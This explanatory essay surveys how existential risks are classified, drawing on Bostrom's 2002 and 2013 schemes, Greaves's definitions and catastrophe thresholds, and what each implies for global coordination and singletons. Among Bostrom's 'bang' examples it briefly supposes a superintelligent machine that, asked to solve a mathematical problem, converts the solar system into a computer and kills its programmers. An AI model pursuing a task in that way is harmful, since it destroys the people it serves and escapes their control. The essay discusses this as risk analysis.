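# How existential risks are classified, and what the classifications imply for global coordination

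## What an existential risk is and why coordination comes into it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, in a paper that also sorted such risks into classes, and philosophers and risk researchers have since proposed many other classifications. Several of these writers also argue for global coordination, meaning any arrangement, from shared norms to a world authority, by which states and other powerful actors adjust their conduct to avoid a common harm. Critics reply that a world authority strong enough to prevent such harm could itself permanently ruin humanity's future.

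An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves mentions the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If he was roughly right, the risk in 1962 was serious even though no catastrophe occurred.

### How bad a global catastrophe has to be

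Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering any risk of severe worldwide damage from which people might still recover. The threshold for "severe" is a convention, and published thresholds differ widely. Bostrom and Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on these risks, set it at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage (reported in Baum, 2009). A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, set it at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million deaths today. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) raised it to 25% and also required severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They kept the 10% threshold for what they call "global decimation risk". They chose 10% to mark a loss with some precedent in history and 25% to mark one without, and they concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary.

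Past pandemics give a feel for the gap. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, put deaths from the 1918 influenza at 100 million on the highest estimate, or 5.4% of the people then alive. That is ten times the Bostrom and Ćirković threshold and only about half of the 10% one. For COVID-19 they give 7 million deaths, with upper estimates near 20 million, so whether it passes even the lowest bar on deaths depends on whose count one believes. (On economic damage it passes more easily.)

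In their own working definitions, Sundaram and Mani describe existential risks as the potential for hazards that could directly or indirectly cause "extinction of humanity or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". They define global catastrophic risks as unusual events with global effects, less severe than existential ones, that could kill at least 10% of the population or alter humanity's future course, but leave recovery possible.

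Sundaram and Mani's working definitions make existential risks and global catastrophic risks mutually exclusive, but elsewhere in the review they treat existential risks as the extreme subset of global catastrophic risks, as most of the field does. More consequentially, their working definition of existential risk excludes a stable world dictatorship, because it is neither an extinction nor, on any ordinary reading, a collapse of society. The philosophical literature treats such a dictatorship as a standard example of an existential catastrophe.

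### Judging the loss

Greaves starts from the narrowest candidate, on which an existential catastrophe is simply the extinction of the human species. This fails quickly. The universe will eventually become uninhabitable, so humanity dies out on every scenario, and only an early end can be the catastrophe. Nor need anything be lost if our descendants evolve into some other species with lives as good as ours. Her repaired version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. But that still omits cases that worry researchers about as much, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence. So Greaves uses premature extinction as a yardstick and counts any event that is about as bad, or worse. (Some people doubt that extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because they give no weight to people who would otherwise never exist. They need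 a different yardstick, as she grants.)

We can judge how bad an event is in hindsight or by expectation. Judging in hindsight means asking whether the event in fact deprived humanity of most of the value of its future. But small acts can have enormous and unforeseeable effects. If you help a stranger across the road, this might slightly change who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children might found a permanent world tyranny. In hindsight, helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not fatal to the approach, since nobody could have used the fact to decide anything. Judging by expectation means asking how much the event lowers the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

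A second choice is whether to define the loss as one of "potential", the word Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord use, or of expected value. The two definitions differ on a case in which a totalitarian government takes over the world, with technology that will very probably keep it in power until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. Greaves calls this case *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) discuss a similar one in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*.

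To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, life under the dictatorship 5, and immediate painless extinction 0. Before the takeover, humanity has an 80% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of early extinction, so the expected value is 80. After the takeover, it has a 1% chance of flourishing and a 99% chance of remaining under the dictatorship, so the expected value is about 6.

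- If only extinction counts, the takeover is no existential catastrophe at all.
- If we judge by results, it is one with 99% probability, and we have to wait to find out.
- If "potential" means the best future that remains possible, nothing has happened. The best future was worth 100 before the takeover and is worth 100 after it.
- If expected value counts, the takeover has destroyed about 93% of it.

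Greaves uses the case to reject "best remaining future" as the meaning of potential. Her reason seems good, since no sane planner would be indifferent to that takeover because of the 1% chance. She also considers reading potential as the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it possibly can. That fails too, since a lasting tyranny is frightening precisely because humanity does not act well in it. She concludes that a repaired notion of potential amounts to expected value under another name. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also favour expected value. On their view, if the rebels win after all, the takeover is still an existential catastrophe, and the rebellion is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value by a comparably huge amount.

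Greaves states the test formally. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

where V is value, p is the probabilities that the evidence supports, p_C is those probabilities adjusted for C happening, and p_X is the same thing for immediate painless extinction. The fraction α is deliberately vague; she suggests 90%, and says 50% would also be reasonable. In the example the left side is about 74 and the right side is 72 or 40, so the takeover qualifies either way.

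How we make this adjustment matters. Suppose people under the dictatorship hope to overthrow it, and then discover that it is unbreakable. If we update on the discovery, expected value falls sharply, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the damage was done years earlier. Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which counts what an event would bring about and ignores what it would merely reveal. Under imaging, the discovery is not a catastrophe, because it does not make the regime permanent. She also requires the loss to be permanent, to exclude a bizarre case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of suffering people this century and then everything returns to normal.

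The usual definition of existential risk depends heavily on the word "value". Kemp and colleagues call it "deeply ambiguous" and a poor foundation for science, since a society would have to spell out its long-term values before applying it. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp go further, arguing that defining existential risk by loss of value ties the whole field to one group's values, because somebody has to decide which futures count as wasted. The objection is much weaker for extinction or the death of billions, which nearly everyone has reason to avoid, than for a future that merely falls short of some philosopher's standards. This difference matters for diplomacy because governments that disagree about what humanity should become can still sign a treaty to prevent its extinction.

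### Four ways to sort the same threats

A classification can sort risks by outcome, by cause, by mechanism or by the response they need. Take an engineered pandemic.

Someone sorting by outcome asks whether people die out, survive but never rebuild, or recover within fifty years. The natural policy is then to fund whatever does most to keep a disaster recoverable, perhaps refuges. Sorting by cause means asking who released the pathogen, and whether it was an accident, a weapons programme or a terrorist group. Laboratory security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA then look like the obvious policies. Sorting by mechanism means tracing how the disease spreads and which systems fail along the way. This favours measures such as food reserves and hospitals that can cope with a surge, most of which would also help in other disasters. Sorting by the response needed means asking who has to act.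 A single rich country might be able to protect the world with a vaccine, but if one careless laboratory anywhere can undo everyone else's precautions, inspections and treaties become priorities.

The pandemic is the same under each classification, and a government could do all of these things. But budgets and attention are limited, so the policy that matches the list's headings has an advantage. Sundaram and Mani think classifications by cause and process are more useful for prevention than those by outcome, as one might expect in a review for a disaster office. Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that a focus on hazards, meaning discrete causes, is too narrow, because existential outcomes may also grow out of social vulnerabilities that nobody would list as a global threat. World dictatorship is also hard to place in a list of hazards such as volcanoes and asteroids,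 though it fits easily in a list of outcomes.

### Public goods and free-riding

The most common argument for coordinating on existential risk comes from economics. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021), written for the International Monetary Fund, defines a public good as one that is open to everybody and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as the metric system. A global public good is one whose benefits reach everyone in the world. Protection from human extinction fits this definition well, because no country can survive human extinction on its own and protecting one country doesn't leave less protection for the others.

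Suppose two states, A and B, can each adopt a safety measure that costs the adopting state 10 and produces benefits worth 16, split equally between the two. The table shows each state's net gain or loss.

| | B adopts the measure | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the measure** | A +6, B +6 | A −2, B +8 |
| **A does not** | A +8, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it doesn't pay, and the same holds for B. So neither pays, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 6. Economists call this free-riding, where each state hopes to be protected while the other pays. The benefit that A's measure brings to B is an externality, an effect on someone who had no part in the decision, and A's government has no selfish reason to count it.

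As more states share a benefit, more worthwhile measures go undone. Suppose a measure costs c and brings a total benefit b, shared equally among n states. The measure is worthwhile for the world whenever b is greater than c, but a selfish state will pay for it alone only if its own share, b/n, is greater than c. If the cost is 10, measures with a total benefit between 10 and 20 go undone with two states, and those with a total benefit between 10 and 1,000 go undone with a hundred.

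Externalities can be harmful too. Suppose each of two states can develop a dangerous technology that earns it 10 and does 16 of expected damage, again split evenly between them. A state that goes ahead alone ends up 2 better off and leaves its neighbour 8 worse off. If both go ahead, both lose 6, and each would lose more by stopping on its own. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, bases his account of extinction risk on this asymmetry between private gain and shared harm in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. He treats the probability of extinction as depending on dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Firms and states capture much of the gain from capability, while the gains from defence spill over to rivals and future generations, so the world gets too much dangerous capability and too little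 defence.

One limit to the argument is that the stakes may be so large that a big country should pay even for selfish reasons. Leigh cites work by the economist Charles Jones in which, on some assumptions, spending 1% of GDP every year to reduce existential risk from AI is worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. If the measure in the table were worth 24 instead of 16, each state's share would be 12, more than the cost, and both would act without a treaty. Free-riding explains some neglect of existential risk, but short-sightedness or disbelief in the danger seems a better explanation when a large state skips a cheap measure that mostly protects its own citizens.

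The other limit concerns people who do not exist yet. Leigh points out that they have the most to gain from humanity's survival but cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance. If a measure costs 10 and brings total benefits of 8 to living people and 100 to later generations, two governments that count only the living will reject it, even if they coordinate perfectly. International agreement can therefore stop states from free-riding on each other without reducing the neglect of future generations.

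Within a country, the government usually solves free-riding by taxing everyone and paying for the good. Chin observes that global institutions often lack the legal authority to do this, and cites the United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2020 as an example of the result. States can still make and keep agreements, and the details depend on the kind of public good. But an obvious idea is to create a global institution that can do what a national government does.

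### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the most complete version of this a "singleton", which he defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself because its followers favour one another. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. However, a world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. All singletons can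 solve global coordination problems. In the example of the two states, a singleton could collect 10 from each and leave both with their 6. Bostrom's own list of uses for a singleton begins with stopping arms races that could end in extinction.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, but he does not assume it would be a good one. When a single state goes bad today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it or intervene, and its citizens can see that neighbouring states are better run. A bad singleton would have no other states to provide these checks, and Bostrom warns that surveillance and other security technology might keep it stable forever.

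## Bostrom's 2002 classification: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed the classification that many later writers revise or attack. The paper grew out of a talk he gave in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). This is probably why nanotechnology appears in nearly every part of the argument.

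Bostrom first sorts risks of every kind by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. A risk is endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them so badly that they could never live the sort of life they aspire to. Combining the three scopes with the two intensities gives six categories. He treats probability separately.

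| | Personal | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endurable** | a broken leg | a flood in one city | a worldwide recession |
| **Terminal** | death, life imprisonment | genocide | existential risk |

A terminal risk need not be fatal. Bostrom's examples include a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people, so an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. Endurable risks can still be horrific. He puts a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years in the endurable row because humanity could eventually recover from either. If the same empire lasted forever, it would move to the bottom right cell.

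He also judges risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to run it did not know this.

### The four classes

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names that allude to T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He distinguishes them partly by whether humanity reaches "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical powers than ours.

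In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either by accident or on purpose. Someone might release bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. Or programmers might ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn the solar system into a calculating device, killing them in the process.

In a crunch, people survive but never reach posthumanity. For example, a war might destroy modern industry after we have used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to extract, so the survivors cannot rebuild. Bostrom also lists a misguided world government, in which a religious or ecological movement takes over, halts technological progress and keeps itself in power with surveillance or mind control. The technology needed to reach posthumanity might also prove too difficult to develop.

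In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow slice of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's examples is an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer, that keeps making itself smarter and then stops anyone else from doing the same. Another is a repressive totalitarian world regime, perhaps founded by the few people who chose the goals of the first superintelligence.

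A whimper begins with a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses nearly everything we value. The main scenario is evolutionary. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spent some of their resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to those that spent everything on growth. (The other scenario is a slow conquest by aliens, which Bostrom is happy to leave to later generations.)

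The classes sort outcomes, so one cause can appear in several of them. A world government is a crunch if it prevents posthumanity and a shriek if it rules over a poor version of it. The classes also don't cover every outcome. If the survivors of a nuclear war died out over five thousand years, their extinction would be too slow for a bang, and it would hardly be a crunch, because human life is supposed to continue in a crunch.

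Cremer and Kemp complain in *Democratising Risk* that using posthumanity as the dividing line puts a fair and sustainable human society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. Under this scheme, a perfectly enforced treaty could also be an existential catastrophe if it permanently banned a technology that posthumanity requires, so anyone who accepts the scheme can support only narrow or temporary bans.

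Bostrom concedes that nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable, a question he leaves open. If a good posthuman world has to include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would be dead.

### Which dangers he thought likeliest

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by their chance of causing extinction, though he offered the ranking mainly as a starting point for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and third the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will shut down. He then listed badly programmed superintelligence, a genetically engineered germ, an accidental release of self-copying robots, and "something unforeseen". Physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom.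 He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and gave shrieks a "substantial" probability.

Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and did not calculate it from the separate risks. He also set no time limit, so the figure is not directly comparable with later estimates for a single century. He added that even a 1% probability would justify serious attention.

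He also claims that human activity produces the top risks in all four classes, except for asteroids, aliens, some versions of the simulation shutdown, and the unforeseen. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with its own new inventions. He warns against relying too heavily on this record, since on any planet where natural disasters had killed everyone, there would be nobody to notice. His claim about human activity is the most useful one in the survey for coordination, because an agreement among people could in principle prevent a danger that people create, but not an asteroid.

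Parts of Bostrom's ranking no longer match the field's concerns. *Democratising Risk* lists the hazards that most texts in the field now discuss: engineered pandemics, artificial general intelligence, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. That list omits nanotechnology, which appeared twice in Bostrom's top six. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that around 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, and that the reverse is now true. Climate change has risen from last place, and Ord takes seriously the risk from supervolcanoes, which Bostrom had left off his list as too unlikely.

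Engineered germs have remained a central worry. Bostrom illustrated the danger with an accident in Australia. Researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice instead created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They then published the work openly.

### Why national bans are not enough

Bostrom's case for international action starts from the fact that people usually learn to manage dangers by suffering from them. We learned a great deal from car crashes and epidemics because most people survived them. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, so precautions have to be funded and taken before the first one. Reducing the risk is also a global public good, so people can free-ride on others' efforts. Bostrom would like everyone to share the cost fairly, but would accept an unfair system if it reduced the risk.

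Cost-sharing is only part of the problem. Even if most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology, a less scrupulous country could still develop it and destroy everyone. How much a single violation matters depends on the technology. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer still prevents most of the harm if a few firms evade it, but a single breach of a ban on robots that copy themselves in the wild could destroy humanity.

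Suppose, for illustration, that 190 countries each have an independent 1% chance per year of releasing such robots. The yearly chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85%. If 150 of them adopt a ban and enforce it perfectly, the other 40 still create a 33% chance per year, and the average wait for disaster rises from about one year to three. With only five holdouts, the yearly chance is 5% and the average wait is twenty years.

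A majority is not nearly enough, as Bostrom says, but a partial ban does delay the danger. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of partial bans, and compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having although they won't stop a determined burglar. I find this persuasive because Bostrom himself only wants to hold the danger off until defences are ready.

Finally, bargaining can block a treaty that would benefit every state. Suppose ten states would each gain 10 from a treaty that works only if all of them join, and nine have signed. The tenth can demand almost 90 for its signature, because the others get nothing without it. Every state would therefore like to sign last, so the talks can collapse. Bostrom concludes that it may be impossible to bribe every irresponsible party into a treaty.

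Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that honest mistakes can have the same effect. If a treaty needs twenty ratifications, and each government has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 64%.

The four classes matter surprisingly little to this argument. It depends on whether one breach is enough to cause an existential disaster, which is determined by the technology rather than by whether the result would be a bang or a shriek. The exception is the evolutionary whimper. Bostrom suggests that a society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies without the tax would then outgrow it. He infers that the only remedy may be a singleton, the single highest-level agency described above. A singleton is a much more demanding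 remedy than a treaty on nanotechnology, and the case for it rests on an eleven-step argument that he calls a "suggestive narrative".

### Force against a state that refuses

Since consensus may be impossible, Bostrom wants powerful states to keep preemptive force as a last resort. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision. Destructive robots are easier to build than defences against them, designs for the robots are already on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. A coalition of states would temporarily limit the uses of assemblers and monitor compliance everywhere. If a state refused to join, the coalition would try persuasion and pressure, then use force if those failed.

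Bostrom considers "the mere decision to go forward" without adequate regulation an act of aggression, even if the state has attacked nobody. He adds that any intervention should use no more force than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, few of whom would be to blame.

Few moral views would forbid a limited strike if a government knew that everyone would otherwise die and that the strike would prevent it. But the case for international action shows only that holdouts are dangerous, which doesn't establish that attacking them would help. Bostrom says that nanotechnology would be hard to regulate because it needs no rare isotopes and no large, recognisable factories. The same features would make it hard to bomb, and bombing can't remove a design from the internet. Bostrom also doesn't discuss what happens if the state that refuses has nuclear weapons.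 A strike could then start a nuclear war, which he ranks second among the bangs.

The attackers might also be wrong about the danger, as the physicists were about the atmosphere. Bostrom and colleagues later showed why this is more likely when several parties can each act alone. Suppose an action is harmful, and each state's estimate of its value contains a random error with a standard deviation equal to the size of the harm. One state has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four states, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is over 80%, even if all of them mean well. The paper does not discuss preventive war, but a strike "for the common interest" fits the model closely, since the most alarmed government is the one that attacks. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each party defer to a majority vote or to an existing institution.

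The UN Security Council is the obvious institution to decide on preventive force. According to the Center for American Progress' *Pushing the UN to Act When It Must*, a UN panel accepted in 2004 that such force might be necessary even against a threat that is not imminent. But the panel's report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), leaves the decision to the Council and asks for credible evidence of both capability and specific intent. It also proposes five tests: the threat must be serious, the purpose proper, force the last resort, the means proportionate, and the consequences probably no worse than those of inaction. Bostrom's proposal includes the last-resort and proportionality tests, but it requires no hostile intent. It also allows one powerful nation to act alone, because Bostrom thinks consensus takes too long. His concern is reasonable, since any of the Council's five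 permanent members can veto a resolution. The panel proposes reforming the Council from within, but that would help little if the danger arrived before the reforms.

Preemption could also damage the trust that treaties need. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq as a way to keep Saddam Hussein from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but found no active nuclear programme and no biological or chemical stockpiles. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) argued that this failure, together with the disorder after the invasion, all but ruled out similar operations. A single mistaken strike can lose the public support that Bostrom hopes to build in advance.

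Bostrom writes of using force to get states "to sign on", which also raises a legal difficulty. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, makes a treaty void if it was procured by force or threats that violate the UN Charter. A government that expects an attack if others learn of its research also has a good reason to hide that research, which would make monitoring harder.

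The threat of force can also support cooperation, because states are more willing to make concessions if they expect cheats to be punished. But this works best when the parties have agreed beforehand on the rule, what counts as evidence of a breach, and who will judge it. Bostrom's argument supports a treaty with penalties agreed in this way far better than it supports a strike by whichever power is most worried.

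Cremer and Kemp attack the proposal more broadly in *Democratising Risk*. They think it is dangerous to give authoritative advice about war based on a speculative thought experiment, and they describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. Their main example is the nuclear threat, which left the US president with sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers had more deaths, even after controlling for the disaster's size. That is only a correlation, and natural disasters differ greatly from nanotechnology. The nuclear example is a closer comparison, and it suggests that preparing for preemption would change the states that prepare.

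### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's other, gentler proposal is "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. With biotechnology, this would mean funding vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. He thinks a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that governments can still influence how fast it arrives and what arrives before it.

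Speeding up protective technologies takes much less coordination than slowing down dangerous ones. One country can pay for vaccine research by itself, and the rest of the world benefits. If one country slows down a dangerous technology alone, its competitors may overtake it, and national bans have the same problem. Cremer and Kemp ask why fine-tuning the pace of many connected technologies around the world should be easier than banning a few, and Bostrom gives no real answer. Their example of a successful ban is the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which the United States had tried in the Vietnam War. The convention seems to have curtailed further research, but it is only one case, and states may have found it easy to give up a weapon of such uncertain value.

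It is also hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen notes that many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, since the United States would have less to fear from retaliation.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early. He argued that we will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help us build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose each technology carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, but developing superintelligence first would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5%. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 76% (0.8 × 0.95) if superintelligence comes first and 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if it comes second.

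This assumes that waiting does not make superintelligence safer. If the extra years of research cut its risk to 5% as well, the two orders would be equally risky, and if they cut it further, the advice would reverse. Nielsen adds that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, although he has come to think it plausible that we will need it for defence.

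Bostrom also recommends vigorously pursuing surveillance technology because it would make regulation easier to enforce. Yet in his own crunch scenario, surveillance is one of the tools that make a misguided world government permanent. He acknowledges in a footnote that dictators could use it, and favours two-way transparency, in which citizens can also watch the surveillance agencies. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Whether it does depends largely on who controls it, and a state that can watch everyone has little reason to accept two-way transparency.

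## Bostrom's 2013 classification: extinction, stagnation, flawed realization and ruination

Bostrom replaced his 2002 bangs and whimpers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The new classes depend on "technological maturity" rather than on posthumanity or how fast a disaster happens. Technological maturity means capabilities close to the feasible maximum in economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably settle other star systems, redesign human biology and run minds on computers, though it would not have to do any of this to count as mature.

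To place a future in the scheme, one can ask four questions in order and stop at the first yes.

1. Does humanity die out before it reaches technological maturity? Bostrom calls this human extinction.
2. Does humanity survive but never reach maturity? This is permanent stagnation.
3. Does it reach maturity in a way that irreversibly forfeits most of the value it could have had? This is flawed realization.
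4. Does it make a good start at maturity and then lose its prospects forever? This is subsequent ruination.

If the answer is no every time, there has been no existential catastrophe, even if billions of people died along the way.

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so our descendants would count even if they were no longer human. A nuclear war whose survivors dwindle to nothing over five thousand years fitted neither the bangs nor the crunches, but it now clearly belongs under extinction. Bostrom also considers whether another intelligent species might evolve after us, since Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left. He thinks this is far from certain, especially if the disaster also killed the great apes, and such a species might not care about anything we value.

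### The subclasses

Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its technology and never gets it back. People would probably try to rebuild, even after a full-scale nuclear war, so something would have to keep them from succeeding, such as the exhausted mines and oil wells described in the 2002 paper. In plateauing, progress levels off somewhere above today's technology but far below technological maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further advances.

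In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. For example, every rebuilt civilisation might rediscover nuclear weapons and fight a war with them. For the cycle to continue, each war must destroy civilisation without killing everyone, and no civilisation can learn from the ruins of the last one. Bostrom points out that the longer such a cycle has to last, the less likely it is. If each round carries a 10% chance that humanity either escapes the cycle or dies out, the chance that the cycle continues is 12% after twenty rounds and about half a percent after fifty.

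Flawed realization has two subclasses. In an unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology and never puts it to good use. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines that are not conscious replace people, so that it might be extremely rich but contain nobody who could enjoy the riches. In an ephemeral realization, mature technology is at first a great success, but the success cannot last because the arrangements behind it are unstable.

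Ephemeral realization can look much like subsequent ruination, but its decline is inevitable from the start. A civilisation whose rival factions were always going to wear each other down is an example of ephemeral realization, whereas one that would have thrived if hostile aliens had not conquered it is an example of ruination. Bostrom includes ruination mainly for completeness, because all we can do about it now is try to reach technological maturity in good condition.

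Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation descriptively, so a historian could in principle establish that humanity had died out or stopped short of mature technology without making an ethical judgment. Flawed realization and ruination require a value judgment, as shrieks did in his earlier classification. Two observers might agree on every fact about a world of contented machines and still disagree about whether it was a good outcome.

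Even the descriptive classes involve value judgments. A historian could confirm that humanity had stagnated, but calling stagnation a catastrophe assumes that the missing technology would have been worth having.

### The size of the loss

In 2013 Bostrom also extended his grid of scope and intensity to include risks that affect many generations and risks that affect nearly all of them. An existential risk is now one that would be crushing for nearly every future generation, and his argument for giving it priority depends on how many people those generations would include.

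Bostrom begins with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considers three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, but the second would end human history. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, which is correct if we count only deaths. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more than that.

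Bostrom puts numbers on this. If Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, the future holds 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8. So cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by that much saves, in expectation,

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million.

He considers this conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With both included, he gets at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He then allows only a 1% chance that this estimate is right, and still values a cut of 10^−20 in existential risk at 10^20 lives. (The inputs actually give 10^30 lives, ten billion times more than he says. It is very hard to notice when a number of this size is wrong.)

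Bostrom uses these sums to derive a rule he calls maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for impartial altruism and accepts that there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since we can never rule out extinction completely, the worst case is always that everyone is about to die, so following maximin would mean choosing whatever would do the most good if that were true.

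### Coordination across generations

Bostrom had already said in 2002 that safety from extinction is a global public good, so states are tempted to free-ride. In 2013 he added another problem, the neglect of people who don't exist yet, which Leigh also describes. On his figure of 10^16 future lives, the eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of the beneficiaries, so even a world state would spend far too little on safety if it answered only to living citizens.

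The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes Bostrom's calculations in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), but he thinks this coordination problem is even harder than it looks. Suppose humanity needs to bring its average risk down to one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. That would use up the allowance for a hundred thousand centuries. Later generations would have to be almost perfectly safe to make up for us, and each would face the same temptation we do. We cannot monitor them or punish them if they give in.

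Thorstad also asks what we may ethically do to bind people who had no say in the agreement. This question is awkward for any solution by treaty, because an ordinary treaty lapses or loses support as governments change, while one that later generations could never escape would permanently bind them to rules their ancestors wrote.

Some measures need less cooperation than that. How many countries must take part depends on the kind of public good. Bostrom's examples range from asteroid defence, which one country could pay for alone, to giving up a dangerous technology, which may require every country capable of developing it to take part. Asteroid detection can also be cheap. Thorstad reports an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the early searches of the 1980s and 1990s cost fourteen cents per life saved in expectation, counting future lives.

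Bostrom draws another reason for coordination from the classes themselves, since a failure to coordinate could cause an ephemeral realization. If humanity reaches maturity while split into competing factions, it may never reunite, especially once the factions have spread through space. They might fight wars or use up the resources of whole star systems in a race to claim them. The old evolutionary whimper could also occur among their machine minds. The period just before maturity might therefore be the last good chance to form a singleton.

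This makes coordination much more central than in 2002, when the four classes hardly mattered to the case for treaties. It is also the most speculative part of the argument. Bostrom doubts that a war between great powers would go on forever, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end it.

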